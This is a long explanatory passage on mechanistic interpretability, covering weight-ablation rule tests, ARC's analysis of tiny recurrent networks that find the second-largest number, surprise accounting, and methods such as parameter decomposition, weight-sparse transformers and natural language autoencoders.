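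For each weight in a sample of nonzero weights, the researchers first ran the network on a body of text twice, once normally and once with the weight set to zero. This is an ablation. At every token, they measured how much the ablation changed the probabilities for the next one. They then gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, the places that accounted for 90 per cent of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side. Gemini wrote 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as a short Python function. For one weight in the Python model, the best was:

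```python
def condition(tokens, pos):
    return tokens[pos].strip() in ['import', 'from']
```

In other words, the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from", which Python programmers use to load code from other files.

To score a rule, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed the weight everywhere, then restored it only where the rule was true. The rule's recovery was the share of the damage to the loss that this undid. In a second test, they restored the weight only where the rule was false, which should undo none of the damage. For the "import" rule, the first test undid all the damage and the second undid none. A rule's score was the lower of its recovery and 1 minus the share of damage undone in the second test, and it needed at least 0.75 to pass. The rule also had to be false at least half the time, because a rule that is always true would recover everything without explaining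 anything. A rule that was true at random for half the tokens would score about 0.5.

Setting a weight to zero has the same effect in equivalent networks, because reordering or rescaling the neurons leaves a zero weight at zero. The test result therefore doesn't depend on the arbitrary part of a weight's value.

A rule could still fit chance patterns in the text Gemini had seen, so the researchers scored each rule again on separate text from the same source. In the strictest test, they used ten more samples and counted a weight only if its average score reached 0.75 and was reliably better than chance.

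| Network | Passed on the original text | Passed on fresh text | Passed the ten-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The first column shows that interpreting weights by looking at examples can mislead. Gemini found a rule that seemed to work for about one in eight of Pythia's weights, but almost all of these rules failed the strictest test. The two story models give the fairest comparison between sparse and dense networks because they share a structure and training text. The share of describable weights was about six times as high in the sparse model as in the dense one.

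Part of that gap may come from the measurement. In the dense networks, hardly any single weight changes the average loss by as much as 0.0001, and smaller effects are hard to separate from noise. In the sparse networks, roughly a quarter of the weights above that level passed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim accept that the weaker weights may give too little signal or have roles their rules cannot express. Even the "import" weight changes the loss by only 0.0004, in a network whose average loss is 2.34.

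The percentages also depend on which language model writes the rules and what the rules may mention. Replacing Gemini with another model changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four networks stayed the same. One weight in the Python model helps to stop the network from closing a quotation too early. Whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string depends on what came before it. The best rule for this weight scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 when they could look back eight tokens. The functions could not express a rule about meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so some weights may have a simple role that the test missed.

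In this study, then, a weight is "interpretable" only in the narrow sense that a short rule about nearby tokens predicts where removing it affects the loss. The rule does not describe what the weight does there, which a reader can learn only by looking at the rest of the neuron. One neuron in the sparse story model is most active for verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". Of its 86 nonzero incoming weights, the researchers examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six of these raise the neuron's activation for verbs of speech, three lower it for verbs of thought such as "believed", and seven respond to punctuation. The other 66 had effects too small to measure on the text the researchers used.

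No one obtained these descriptions by reading the weights. The "import" weight sits in row 690, column 1203 of a table, and neither its position nor its value visibly relates to Python's import statement. The researchers had to run the network with and without the weight to find the relationship. Reading a sparse network does show which possible connections are missing, because each zero marks a missing connection and the great majority of the weights are zero. In a dense network, a reader can rule out very few connections this way.

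### How much of the clarity comes from labels

Some researchers doubt that networks are unusual in this respect. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that symbolic models look readable because people have given their parts helpful names. A standard example is a diagram of causes in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram is easy to follow, but the calculation would be identical if the boxes were named with random strings. The same diagram could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects work the next day. For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting a model's internal quantities to things in the world, and labelling a quantity "rain" asserts that connection without establishing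 it. Checking that a box labelled "tree" corresponds to trees is as hard as checking it for a neuron.

The argument is sound for a model that has learned its own variables, where a label is somebody's guess. It is weaker for most programs that people write by hand. If the number in the "rain" box comes from a rain gauge, the label records its source, and a reader can check that. Some programs hardly need labels at all. Renaming `first` and `second` in the second-largest function to random strings would slow a reader down, but the proof that the function works would still hold, because it depends on how the function compares numbers and stores positions. The task is also about numbers, so the reader doesn't have to match the variables to anything in the outside world.

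A commenter on Wentworth's post objected to its title, arguing that a model that solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than one that needs 5,000. But the commenter agreed with Wentworth about more capable systems, saying that a symbolic system with very broad abilities would have billions of unlabelled parts inferred from data and would be as hard to read as a network.

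A system that can discuss tyres, tax law and Thai cooking has to store a great many facts and their exceptions, and people could not have entered and named them all by hand. This is the strongest reason to doubt that another technology would have avoided the problem. But parts of a very large system can still be readable, such as the filter for muted words in X's code. The two story models suggest that how a network is trained affects how far it can be read part by part, since they had the same structure and text but differed in whether training forced weights to zero. They do not show that a readable network can be equally capable, because forcing most weights to zero usually makes a network less capable.

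## A worked reading of networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

In a small enough network, a reader can study all the weights together instead of testing them one at a time. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks that serve as test cases for explaining a network completely. Each network has between 8 and 1,408 weights and performs one simple task. ARC has spent the most time on those that find the position of the second-largest number in a list, as the Python function `second_largest` does. Its researchers believe they fully understand the one with 10 weights and more or less understand the one with 32, but they do not fully understand one with 432 weights, despite putting a lot of work into it.

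### The update rule and a hand-built network

These networks are recurrent, which means that they read a list one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. Between steps the network keeps a hidden state, which is one activation per neuron, all zero at the start. Each new number x changes the state as follows:

```
new state = ReLU(A * old state + B * x)
```

A is a table with one weight for every pair of neurons, including each neuron's effect on itself, and B has one weight per neuron. After the last number, a third table, C, turns the state into a score for each position in the list, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. A network with two neurons and a list of two numbers has 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 weights. Four neurons and three numbers require 16 + 4 + 12 = 32 weights, and 16 neurons and ten numbers require 256 + 16 + 160 = 432.

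In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. ARC built a ten-weight network by hand that always finds it, using only the weights 1 and −1. In Python, with the neurons named p and q, it looks like this:

```python
def smaller_of_two(x0, x1):
    p, q = 0, 0
    for x in (x0, x1):
        p, q = relu(x - p + q), relu(p - q - x)
    return [p - q, q - p]
```

For the list 3, 5, the first step gives p = ReLU(3) = 3 and q = ReLU(−3) = 0. The second step gives p = ReLU(5 − 3 + 0) = 2 and q = ReLU(3 − 0 − 5) = 0. The scores are 2 for position 0 and −2 for position 1, so the answer is position 0, where the 3 is.

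| List | p, q after the first number | p, q after the second number | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 3, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, −2 | Position 0 (the 3) |
| 5, 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 2 | −2, 2 | Position 1 (the 3) |
| −4, 1 | 0, 4 | 5, 0 | 5, −5 | Position 0 (the −4) |

After the first number, p − q equals x0, because p holds x0 if it is positive and q holds its absolute value if it is negative. The next step therefore gives p = ReLU(x1 − x0) and q = ReLU(x0 − x1), so the score for position 0 is x1 − x0, which is positive exactly when the first number is smaller. This argument covers every pair of different numbers, just as the argument for `second_largest` covered every list.

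### Reading the trained ten-weight network

Training produced a less tidy network, which gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong when the pairs are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero. To explain this error rate, ARC first rescaled the neurons so that the weights in B were exactly 1 and −1. This rescaling does not change what a ReLU network computes. The other eight weights then had the same signs as in the hand-built version. In A, each neuron's weight on itself lay between −1 and 0, and its weight on the other neuron was at least 1.

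Next, ARC found the network's linear pieces, the formulas that apply for each pattern of neurons on and off. As an invented example, suppose the first number, x0, is positive, so that p holds it and q is zero. Suppose also that p's weight on itself is −0.8, its weight on q is 1.2, and C is the same as in the hand-built network. After the second number, x1, p = ReLU(x1 − 0.8x0) and q = ReLU(1.2x0 − x1).

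| Size of the second number | Neurons on | Score for position 1 minus score for position 0 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1.2x0 | p | 1.6x0 − 2x1 |
| Between 0.8x0 and 1.2x0 | p and q | 4x0 − 4x1 |
| Less than 0.8x0 | q | 2.4x0 − 2x1 |

If the second number is more than 1.2x0, the formula is negative and the network correctly answers position 0. If it is less than 0.8x0, the formula is positive and the network correctly answers position 1. When the two numbers are close, the answer is reliable only if the formula's two coefficients are equal, which they are here because 0.8 and 1.2 average to 1. If the 1.2 were 1.201, the formula would be 4.002x0 − 4x1, and the network would give the wrong answer for 1 and 1.0003.

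A negative first number leads to three more pieces, making six in all. ARC compared the coefficients in each piece of the trained network. Four pieces always gave the right answer. In the other two, where both neurons are on, the coefficients agreed to within about one part in 2,048.

The error rate follows from that figure. Each pair of numbers is a point on a plane, and a perfect network would change its answer along the diagonal line where the numbers are equal. The trained network changes its answer along a line tilted by about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the centre. It makes mistakes only in the two wedges between these lines, which together cover 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π in a full circle. Pairs from the normal distribution are equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre, so the error rate should be 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. The measured rate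 is very close to this.

ARC obtained the estimate with a few calculations, without running the network on any pairs. Testing would have needed tens of thousands of pairs to reach the same precision.

This reading shows whether the network works, by giving its error rate, and why, because the rate follows from how the two neurons compare the numbers. It also shows where the mistakes are, so someone who planned to use the network on pairs of nearly identical measurements could tell from the same formulas that its error rate would be much higher than 1 in 13,000. ARC understood the fault well enough to remove it in the hand-built network, which came out of this analysis. The reading explains less about why training arrived at these weights, though a low loss probably required the coefficients to be almost equal.

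### What ARC counts as an explanation

ARC calls a figure like the 1 in 13,000 a mechanistic estimate because it is deduced from the network's structure and weights. Estimating accuracy from a test score requires assuming that untested inputs are like the tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how strict this distinction is. Suppose the only thing known about a program's structure is a rough argument that its average output is 0, and the program then outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic method may count only the inputs it has checked, so if there are a million possible inputs, its estimate is 100 in a million.

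ARC wants such estimates mainly because sampling is bad at measuring rare failures. In one of its examples, a failure requires three unrelated conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can measure the conditions separately with about three million samples and multiply the results to get the failure's probability, one in a billion billion. Observing the failure directly would take about a billion billion samples.

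A mechanistic estimate can be very poor. For a network that chooses one of ten positions, 10 per cent is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy that requires no analysis. ARC therefore judges estimates in two ways. One is to compare the error with the amount of computation used. Each run of the 432-weight network takes about 2,900 multiply-and-add steps, so testing it on 1,000 random lists takes about 2.9 million. Sampling in this way typically gives an accuracy within 0.7 percentage points of the true value. A mechanistic method matches sampling if it gets as close with the same amount of computation. Because a method could do this once by luck, ARC averages the squared error over many versions of the network, made by adding noise to the weights or by training with different seeds.

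ARC's other measure, surprise accounting, scores how surprising a network's behaviour still is once someone has the explanation. It counts surprise in bits, and one bit is the surprise of correctly calling one coin toss. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* applies it to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, that is as surprising as correctly calling 256 coin tosses. An explanation can reduce the surprise, but each coincidence it points out in the circuit adds some back.

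| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR, which is true three-quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The final explanation works because the patterns make one half of the circuit the exact opposite of the other, and "this or its opposite" is always true. The pattern of NOT gates hardly helps unless the reader also notices the pattern of ANDs and ORs.

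ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise, in bits, is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. For the ten-weight network, ARC counted about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing the coefficients in the four reliable pieces, and 11 for each near-equality in the other two. The sizes of the weights already determine those four comparisons, as they did in the invented example, so the total could arguably be 36. Nobody can measure the amount of selection exactly, but ARC finds 40 bits plausible because training probably had to bring the coefficients close together.

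These counts also depend on which alternatives the reader considers possible. Specifying the OR gate takes one bit only if the gate had to be either AND or OR, and it would take more with a longer list of possible gates.

### Symmetries at 32 weights

Checking every piece is feasible with ten weights, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the length of the input list. After the first number, only two patterns are possible, one for positive numbers and one for negative. In a network with two neurons, each later number can multiply the number of patterns by four, so the ten-weight network has at most eight, of which six occur. The 32-weight network has at most 512, and the 432-weight network has at most 2¹⁴⁵, a number with 44 digits. Many of these patterns cannot occur, but ARC expects that in deep networks a full list of pieces would still contain far more bits than the weights,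 and that going through it would take far more computation than sampling.

Symmetry can reduce the number of pieces a reader has to check. In the hand-built network, reversing the signs of both inputs has the same effect as swapping p and q, so a reader who has checked the three pieces where the first number is positive does not need to check the other three. A trained network usually has only approximate symmetries, and anyone who relies on them has to estimate the resulting error.

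The 32-weight network finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy. ARC used several approximate symmetries to produce two estimates of that accuracy, one requiring more computing than the other. Both were roughly as good as sampling with the same amount of computing. ARC thinks this is more or less a full understanding, though it is less sure of this than it was for the ten-weight network. The analysis again helped ARC build a better network by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99 per cent.

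### Running maxima at 432 weights

The 432-weight network reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. After rescaling its neurons, ARC noticed that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. With the weights rounded, their rules are:

```
n2 = ReLU(old n2 + old n4)
n4 = ReLU(x - old n2 - old n4)
```

The activations of neurons 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. If the sum is M before the network reads a number x, it is M + ReLU(x − M) afterwards, which equals the larger of M and x. Neuron 2 holds the maximum up to the previous number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it.

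Three more neurons build on these:

```
n6 = ReLU(old n2 - x)
n7 = ReLU(old n2 + old n4 - x)
n1 = ReLU(old n2 + old n4 + old n6 - old n7 - x)
```

Suppose the network's first four numbers are 4, 9, 7 and 2. The rounded rules give these activations:

| Latest number | n2 | n4 | n6 | n7 | n1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

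Neuron 7 holds the maximum minus the latest number, which is 9 − 2 = 7 in the last row. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same but leave one earlier number out of the maximum. Neuron 6 leaves out the previous number, here the 7, and the maximum is still 9. Neuron 1 leaves out the number before that, the 9, so the maximum falls to 7 and the activation is 7 − 2 = 5. These "all but one" maxima are useful because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the maximum then falls to the second-largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a 22-neuron network that computes all ten such maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time.

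ARC could not turn this reading into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy, and gives three reasons. Most of the 11 other neurons have many more significant connections, so their rules do not simplify in the same way. ARC also could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the hand-built network, so the trained network may find the answer differently. Finally, the rules above use rounded weights, and ARC has not worked out the effect of the rounding. This effect matters more for neurons that depend on several others. If the weights that preserve the maximum were 0.98 instead of 1, a maximum would shrink to 85 per cent of its size after eight steps, and a smaller number could then replace it.

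Training might be able to produce weights that need less rounding. *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (2026) argues that very small recurrent networks can learn exact logical rules, and that the usual loss function prevents this because it keeps enlarging the weights after the answers are right. ARC used that loss function for its networks. But the paper deals with logic on true-or-false values, and comparing ten arbitrary numbers may not reduce to such rules.

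### Whether the standard is too strict

By a looser standard, people have explained much more of the 432-weight network. In the comments on *AlgZoo*, one commenter studied what neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the rest of the network, and found that it is close to a multiple of the largest number so far plus a multiple of the second-largest, where the multipliers depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The fit had an R² of 0.992, though only about 0.95 for some subsets of the data. ARC's reading suggests why this would hold for neuron 6. That neuron receives the maximum of everything before the previous number, which is the second-largest if the previous number was the largest, and the largest otherwise. The commenter could only partly explain how the weights produce the formula, and had not worked out how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

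Another commenter, Martin Keane, proposed an answer. As the network reads a list, its hidden state moves along a spiral, and table C converts the angle it has reached into a position. A shift about a quarter of the size separates lists in which the largest number comes before the second-largest from lists in which it comes after. Keane also found that removing almost any neuron sharply reduced the network's accuracy, so a full explanation probably has to account for most of them.

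To see the spiral more clearly, Keane replaced all but the two largest numbers in each list with zero. The network then got every list right, so its mistakes on ordinary lists must depend on the other eight numbers. An account based on the simplified lists may accurately describe how the network succeeds, but it cannot explain why the network fails 4.7 per cent of the time.

A commenter asked Keane to turn the description into a mechanistic estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane worked out which neurons are on for each placement of the two largest numbers, which makes the rest of the calculation linear, but did not reach an accuracy figure in the comments.

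ARC's standard therefore seems reasonable for the question of whether a network works. Someone who had read all these descriptions but never tested the network could not say whether it was right 95 per cent of the time or 85. For `second_largest` or merge sort, explaining the method also shows that the answers are correct, so no separate estimate is needed, but an explanation of a network that is sometimes wrong has to account for its mistakes too.

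The standard is too strict as a test of whether anyone has learned why a network works. The argument about neurons 2 and 4 explains how they keep a running maximum, even though it does not give an accuracy figure, and an engineer who wanted to alter that part would know which weights to change. The partial reading also gave ARC the idea for a network that is right 99 per cent of the time.

ARC does not require an explanation to make sense to a person, so in one respect it asks for less than most people mean by understanding. It expects that explanations of large networks will be written in a formal language and could be as long and unreadable as the networks themselves. An algorithm would use the explanation to calculate the estimate. A user could then learn whether a network works without learning why, and ARC says its approach is perhaps not "interpretability".

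ARC has not defined its central term, "mechanistic", precisely either. In a 2026 overview of its research, it acknowledged that it has only rules of thumb, such as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the researchers who study networks' internal mechanisms share no formal definition of a mechanistic description.

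### Earlier readings of small networks

Researchers had published detailed explanations of small networks before AlgZoo, usually without asking for an estimate of this kind. A well-known case is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. One explanation, called the Clock, is that the network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. Later work found that some networks use a different method, called the Pizza. According to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, small changes to a network's structure can switch it from one method to another. A reader who has fully explained one network may therefore have to start again with the next, even if it does the same task.

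Stephen Casper set a harder puzzle, asking people to work out the hidden rule a small transformer used to label its inputs. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn did not find a short program for the rule, but argued convincingly that looking for one was not practical. Casper marked the puzzle "solved*", according to *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2*. Surprise accounting allows for this outcome, since ARC accepts a table listing every input and its output if no explanation has a lower total.

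In the puzzles that Bau Lab published in April 2026, contestants receive two small transformers and have to describe each one's algorithm in a notebook that is "clean and easy to follow". Both networks are 100 per cent accurate, so the descriptions don't have to account for any mistakes.

### Estimates for random networks

ARC's best results so far are for networks with random weights, which perform no useful task. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. For example, if a neuron's sum has a standard normal distribution, we can calculate that its average output after ReLU is about 0.40 without running the network on any inputs. The average for a neuron in the next layer depends on these averages and the weights. More detailed versions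 of the method also track how the activations vary together.

In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same compute when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller when there were four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method also relies on the weights being random. Training adjusts many weights to one another to lower the loss, and Wu and colleagues expect that an estimate for a trained network would need information about how training did this.

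ARC has since run a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks. Its second phase, which closed on 17 October 2026, used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. When ARC announced the contest, it wrote that trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models", so it hopes to begin with random weights and adjust the estimate after each step of training. The networks that find the second-largest number may be especially difficult because they are recurrent. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than the layered ones, because reusing the same weights at every step can create complicated patterns that are very unlikely when each layer has its own weights.

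## Recovering mechanisms in larger networks with software tools

ARC could not fully explain a network of 432 weights, and language models have millions or billions. Researchers who study larger networks therefore use software to divide a network into parts that are easier to understand than neurons or single weights, then try to work out what each part does. They call this mechanistic interpretability. The software can divide the activations, which change with the input, or the weights, which do not.

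### Activations or weights

A common tool for analyzing activations is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations by adding up a few directions from a long list. The list can be long enough to include every feature the first network stores in superposition. But Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training rewards only accurate rebuilding, so a direction need not mean anything to people. A person or another model has to label each direction by looking at the texts where it is most active. Researchers usually test a label by how well it predicts the direction's activity on other text. A label can pass this test by describing something that usually accompanies the real feature, and it may then fail on a different kind of text.

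Transcoders are similar, but they imitate a layer's calculation and not only its result, so researchers can trace how one feature leads to another. Šekrst and Geld discuss a 2025 example in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the trace, a "Texas" feature became active before the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This tested the explanation, because a wrong one would probably have predicted an effect that did not occur. The test was also done on Claude itself, whereas the trace described a substitute network that might reach the same outputs in another way. But it confirmed only one step in the answer to one question, and each such trace takes a lot of human work.

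Dividing up activations helps a reader see what a network represents at a given point in a run. It is less useful for identifying which weights perform a computation, because the parts of a transcoder do not correspond to particular weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that this makes it hard to edit a network precisely or to predict how it will behave on a different kind of text. They divide up the weights instead. The resulting parts belong to the network itself, so a reader can remove or change one and run the network again. The reader still has to work out what each part does by looking at the texts where it affects the output.

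### Splitting the weights into simple pieces

Bushnaq's method splits each table of weights into pieces that add up to the original table. A piece consists of two lists of numbers. It multiplies the incoming activations by the first list and adds the products to get a single number, then multiplies the second list by that number to get its share of the output. Here is an invented example with two activations and two outputs:

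```
original      piece 1      piece 2
3   1         2   2        1  -1
3  -3    =    0   0    +   3  -3
```

Piece 1 has the lists 1, 1 and 2, 0, so it responds to the sum of the activations. Piece 2 has the lists 1, −1 and 1, 3, so it responds to their difference. If the activations are 1 and 1, piece 1 produces the whole output, 4 and 0. If they are 1 and −1, piece 2 produces the whole output, 2 and 6. Both calculations use every weight in the original table, but each needs only one piece.

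The method trains the pieces to find a useful split among the endless ways to divide a table like this. An auxiliary network estimates, from 0 to 1, how necessary each piece is at each token, and a penalty keeps the total low. The software then removes unnecessary pieces, wholly or partly, and measures how much the network's predictions change. Training adjusts the pieces and the estimates to make that change small. Another penalty discourages pieces that many tokens need, since such a piece may be doing two unrelated jobs. Anything in the original table that the pieces don't cover goes into a remainder, which must also be removable.

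The software chooses some of the removals at random. For others, it searches for the combination of full and partial removals that does the most damage. This search is the main difference from the team's earlier method, and it rules out explanations that only appear to work. Suppose one piece raises the score of a word by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that always removed all the supposedly unnecessary pieces together would count both as unnecessary, even though removing either alone would change the score.

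A worse case is a decomposition that works like a lookup table. The software could create a separate piece for each training text, made to reproduce the network's output on that text, and count every other piece as unnecessary there. The outputs would match perfectly, but the pieces would have nothing to do with how the network works and would be useless on a new text. The search for damaging removals prevents this because it can leave pieces made for other texts switched on. It also lets explanations combine, so if one set of pieces explains the network's output on one text and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should still give about the right output on both.

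Bushnaq and colleagues tried the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They split the 24 tables in its layers, which hold about 28 million of those weights, and left out the tables that convert words into numbers and back. The software could use up to 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, with an average of 205 needed per token. When they repeated the process with limits between half and four times as high, the number of pieces used hardly changed. Transcoders used nearly as many features as their limit allowed, which suggests that some of those features depend on the software's settings and not on the network.

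On text that the team kept for evaluation, the original network had a loss of 2.71. With only the necessary pieces, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off for counting a piece as necessary. The original network had reached that level after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. The pieces therefore still work on new text of the same kind, but the method leaves out much of the network's ability. The guarantee against damaging removals is also weak. When the software searched for 20 steps, the removals it found changed the predictions moderately, by 0.8 on the team's measure. After 320 steps, the change was 40, and the predictions had little in common with the original ones.

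### How the network predicts "her"

The 67-million-weight model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" after the words "The princess lost". Bushnaq's team looked for the smallest set of pieces that would produce this prediction. They searched twice, once requiring the set to still produce it when other pieces were removed in damaging ways, and once without that requirement.

| Pieces in the set | Probability of "her" with only these pieces | With random partial removal of the others | With the most damaging removal found |
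|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |

The six pieces make an appealing explanation. Four detect that "princess" is female and use attention to carry this information to the next word. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The explanation also passes a test on a new input, since the same six pieces predict "her" after "The lady lost".

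But the last column of the table shows that other pieces can completely overturn the prediction. The six pieces raise the probability of "her" without suppressing the calculations that favour other words. The first column also suggests this, since the six pieces give "her" a higher probability than the complete network does. The set of 150 is a better account, but its probability for "her" also falls under damaging removals, and the team did not try to explain the whole set.

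Some of the explanation does hold in the complete network. Removing only the piece that delivers the information about "princess" in the last layer changes the most probable word from "her" to "his". For "The prince lost", the team found a circuit of 160 pieces, which includes 95 of the 150 in the same positions but not the path for femaleness. A six-piece circuit from the prince sentence also gives "his" when applied to the princess sentence. Male pronouns therefore seem to be the default, which the network overrides when it detects a woman.

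Even the larger circuits show only which pieces influence which others and how strongly, which is not enough to calculate the network's output. Bushnaq and colleagues also think that much published research on circuits has the six-piece problem, because researchers usually test a circuit by removing everything outside it at once.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a less demanding method that illustrates the trade-off. The method approximates each table as the product of two tables of mostly zeros, which requires no auxiliary network and less than 1 per cent of the data that competing methods used. Yan, Huang and colleagues applied it to one table of a model with 27 billion weights, about 400 times as many as Bushnaq's model. They chose each circuit on one set of examples and tested it on others, so their circuits do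 hold for new examples of the same tasks, such as choosing a pronoun. In those tests, however, they fixed all the other parts at their average values and did not look for the most damaging combination.

### Editing one piece by hand

If a reader has correctly identified what a piece does, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq's team found a piece that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but little or not at all on other colons. They replaced its second list to make it strongly favour the letter "o", which after a colon makes a surprised face. The edited network completed emoticons this way, but the edit also had some side effects on other text.

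For comparison, the team trained a small addition to the same table to do the same job. With 10 training examples, the addition disturbed the words around an emoticon less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The hand edit is good evidence that the team had understood the piece, but it is not yet a better way to change a network than training. The team also say they picked a favourable case, because a few of the model's pieces dealt almost exclusively with emoticons.

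### Training a network to be readable

Another approach is to train a simpler network from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained networks at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. After each training step, the software kept only the largest weights in each table. It gradually lowered the number it kept, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest networks. Each neuron can then draw on only a few others, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

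The team devised 20 tasks in which the network had to choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a set loss while the rest of the network stayed at its average activations. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in a dense network with a similar loss on general code. Removing a circuit alone badly damaged performance on its task, so the network depended on it.

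The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. One neuron detects both single and double quotation marks, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention step uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the place where the quoted text should end.

A second circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. The following invented example, with a cut-off of 0.15 for the average, shows how this can fail.

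| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted | Closing brackets needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
| Simple list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 |

Gao's team predicted both kinds of failure from the circuit, then confirmed them in the complete network. Long lists also caused errors in dense networks of similar ability, which the team had not analyzed. Correctly predicting errors on a kind of input not used to find the circuit is stronger evidence for the explanation than a successful test on held-out examples, which might never have included a long enough list.

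Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as dense networks of comparable ability. At a fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the loss worse. Making the network larger improves both, but the team has had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and does not expect sparse networks ever to match the leading models. Each explanation took about a day of work, and the team chose the three circuits partly because they looked simple. They think the bracket circuit would have been hard to find without a task to guide the search, because its six main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

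To study networks that already exist, the team trained a sparse network alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. They changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense network's activations. The dense network then became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment with a different signal had a weaker effect. The results suggest that parts of a readable, sparse network can correspond to parts of an ordinary, dense one, but the team calls these results preliminary.

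### Describing activations in words

The methods so far produce diagrams and lists of parts that specialists have to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that produces sentences instead. It uses two adapted copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text that preceded each activation. They then rewarded the first copy whenever its description helped the second rebuild the activation more accurately. The finished tools score between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average activation every time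 and 1 means rebuilding each activation exactly.

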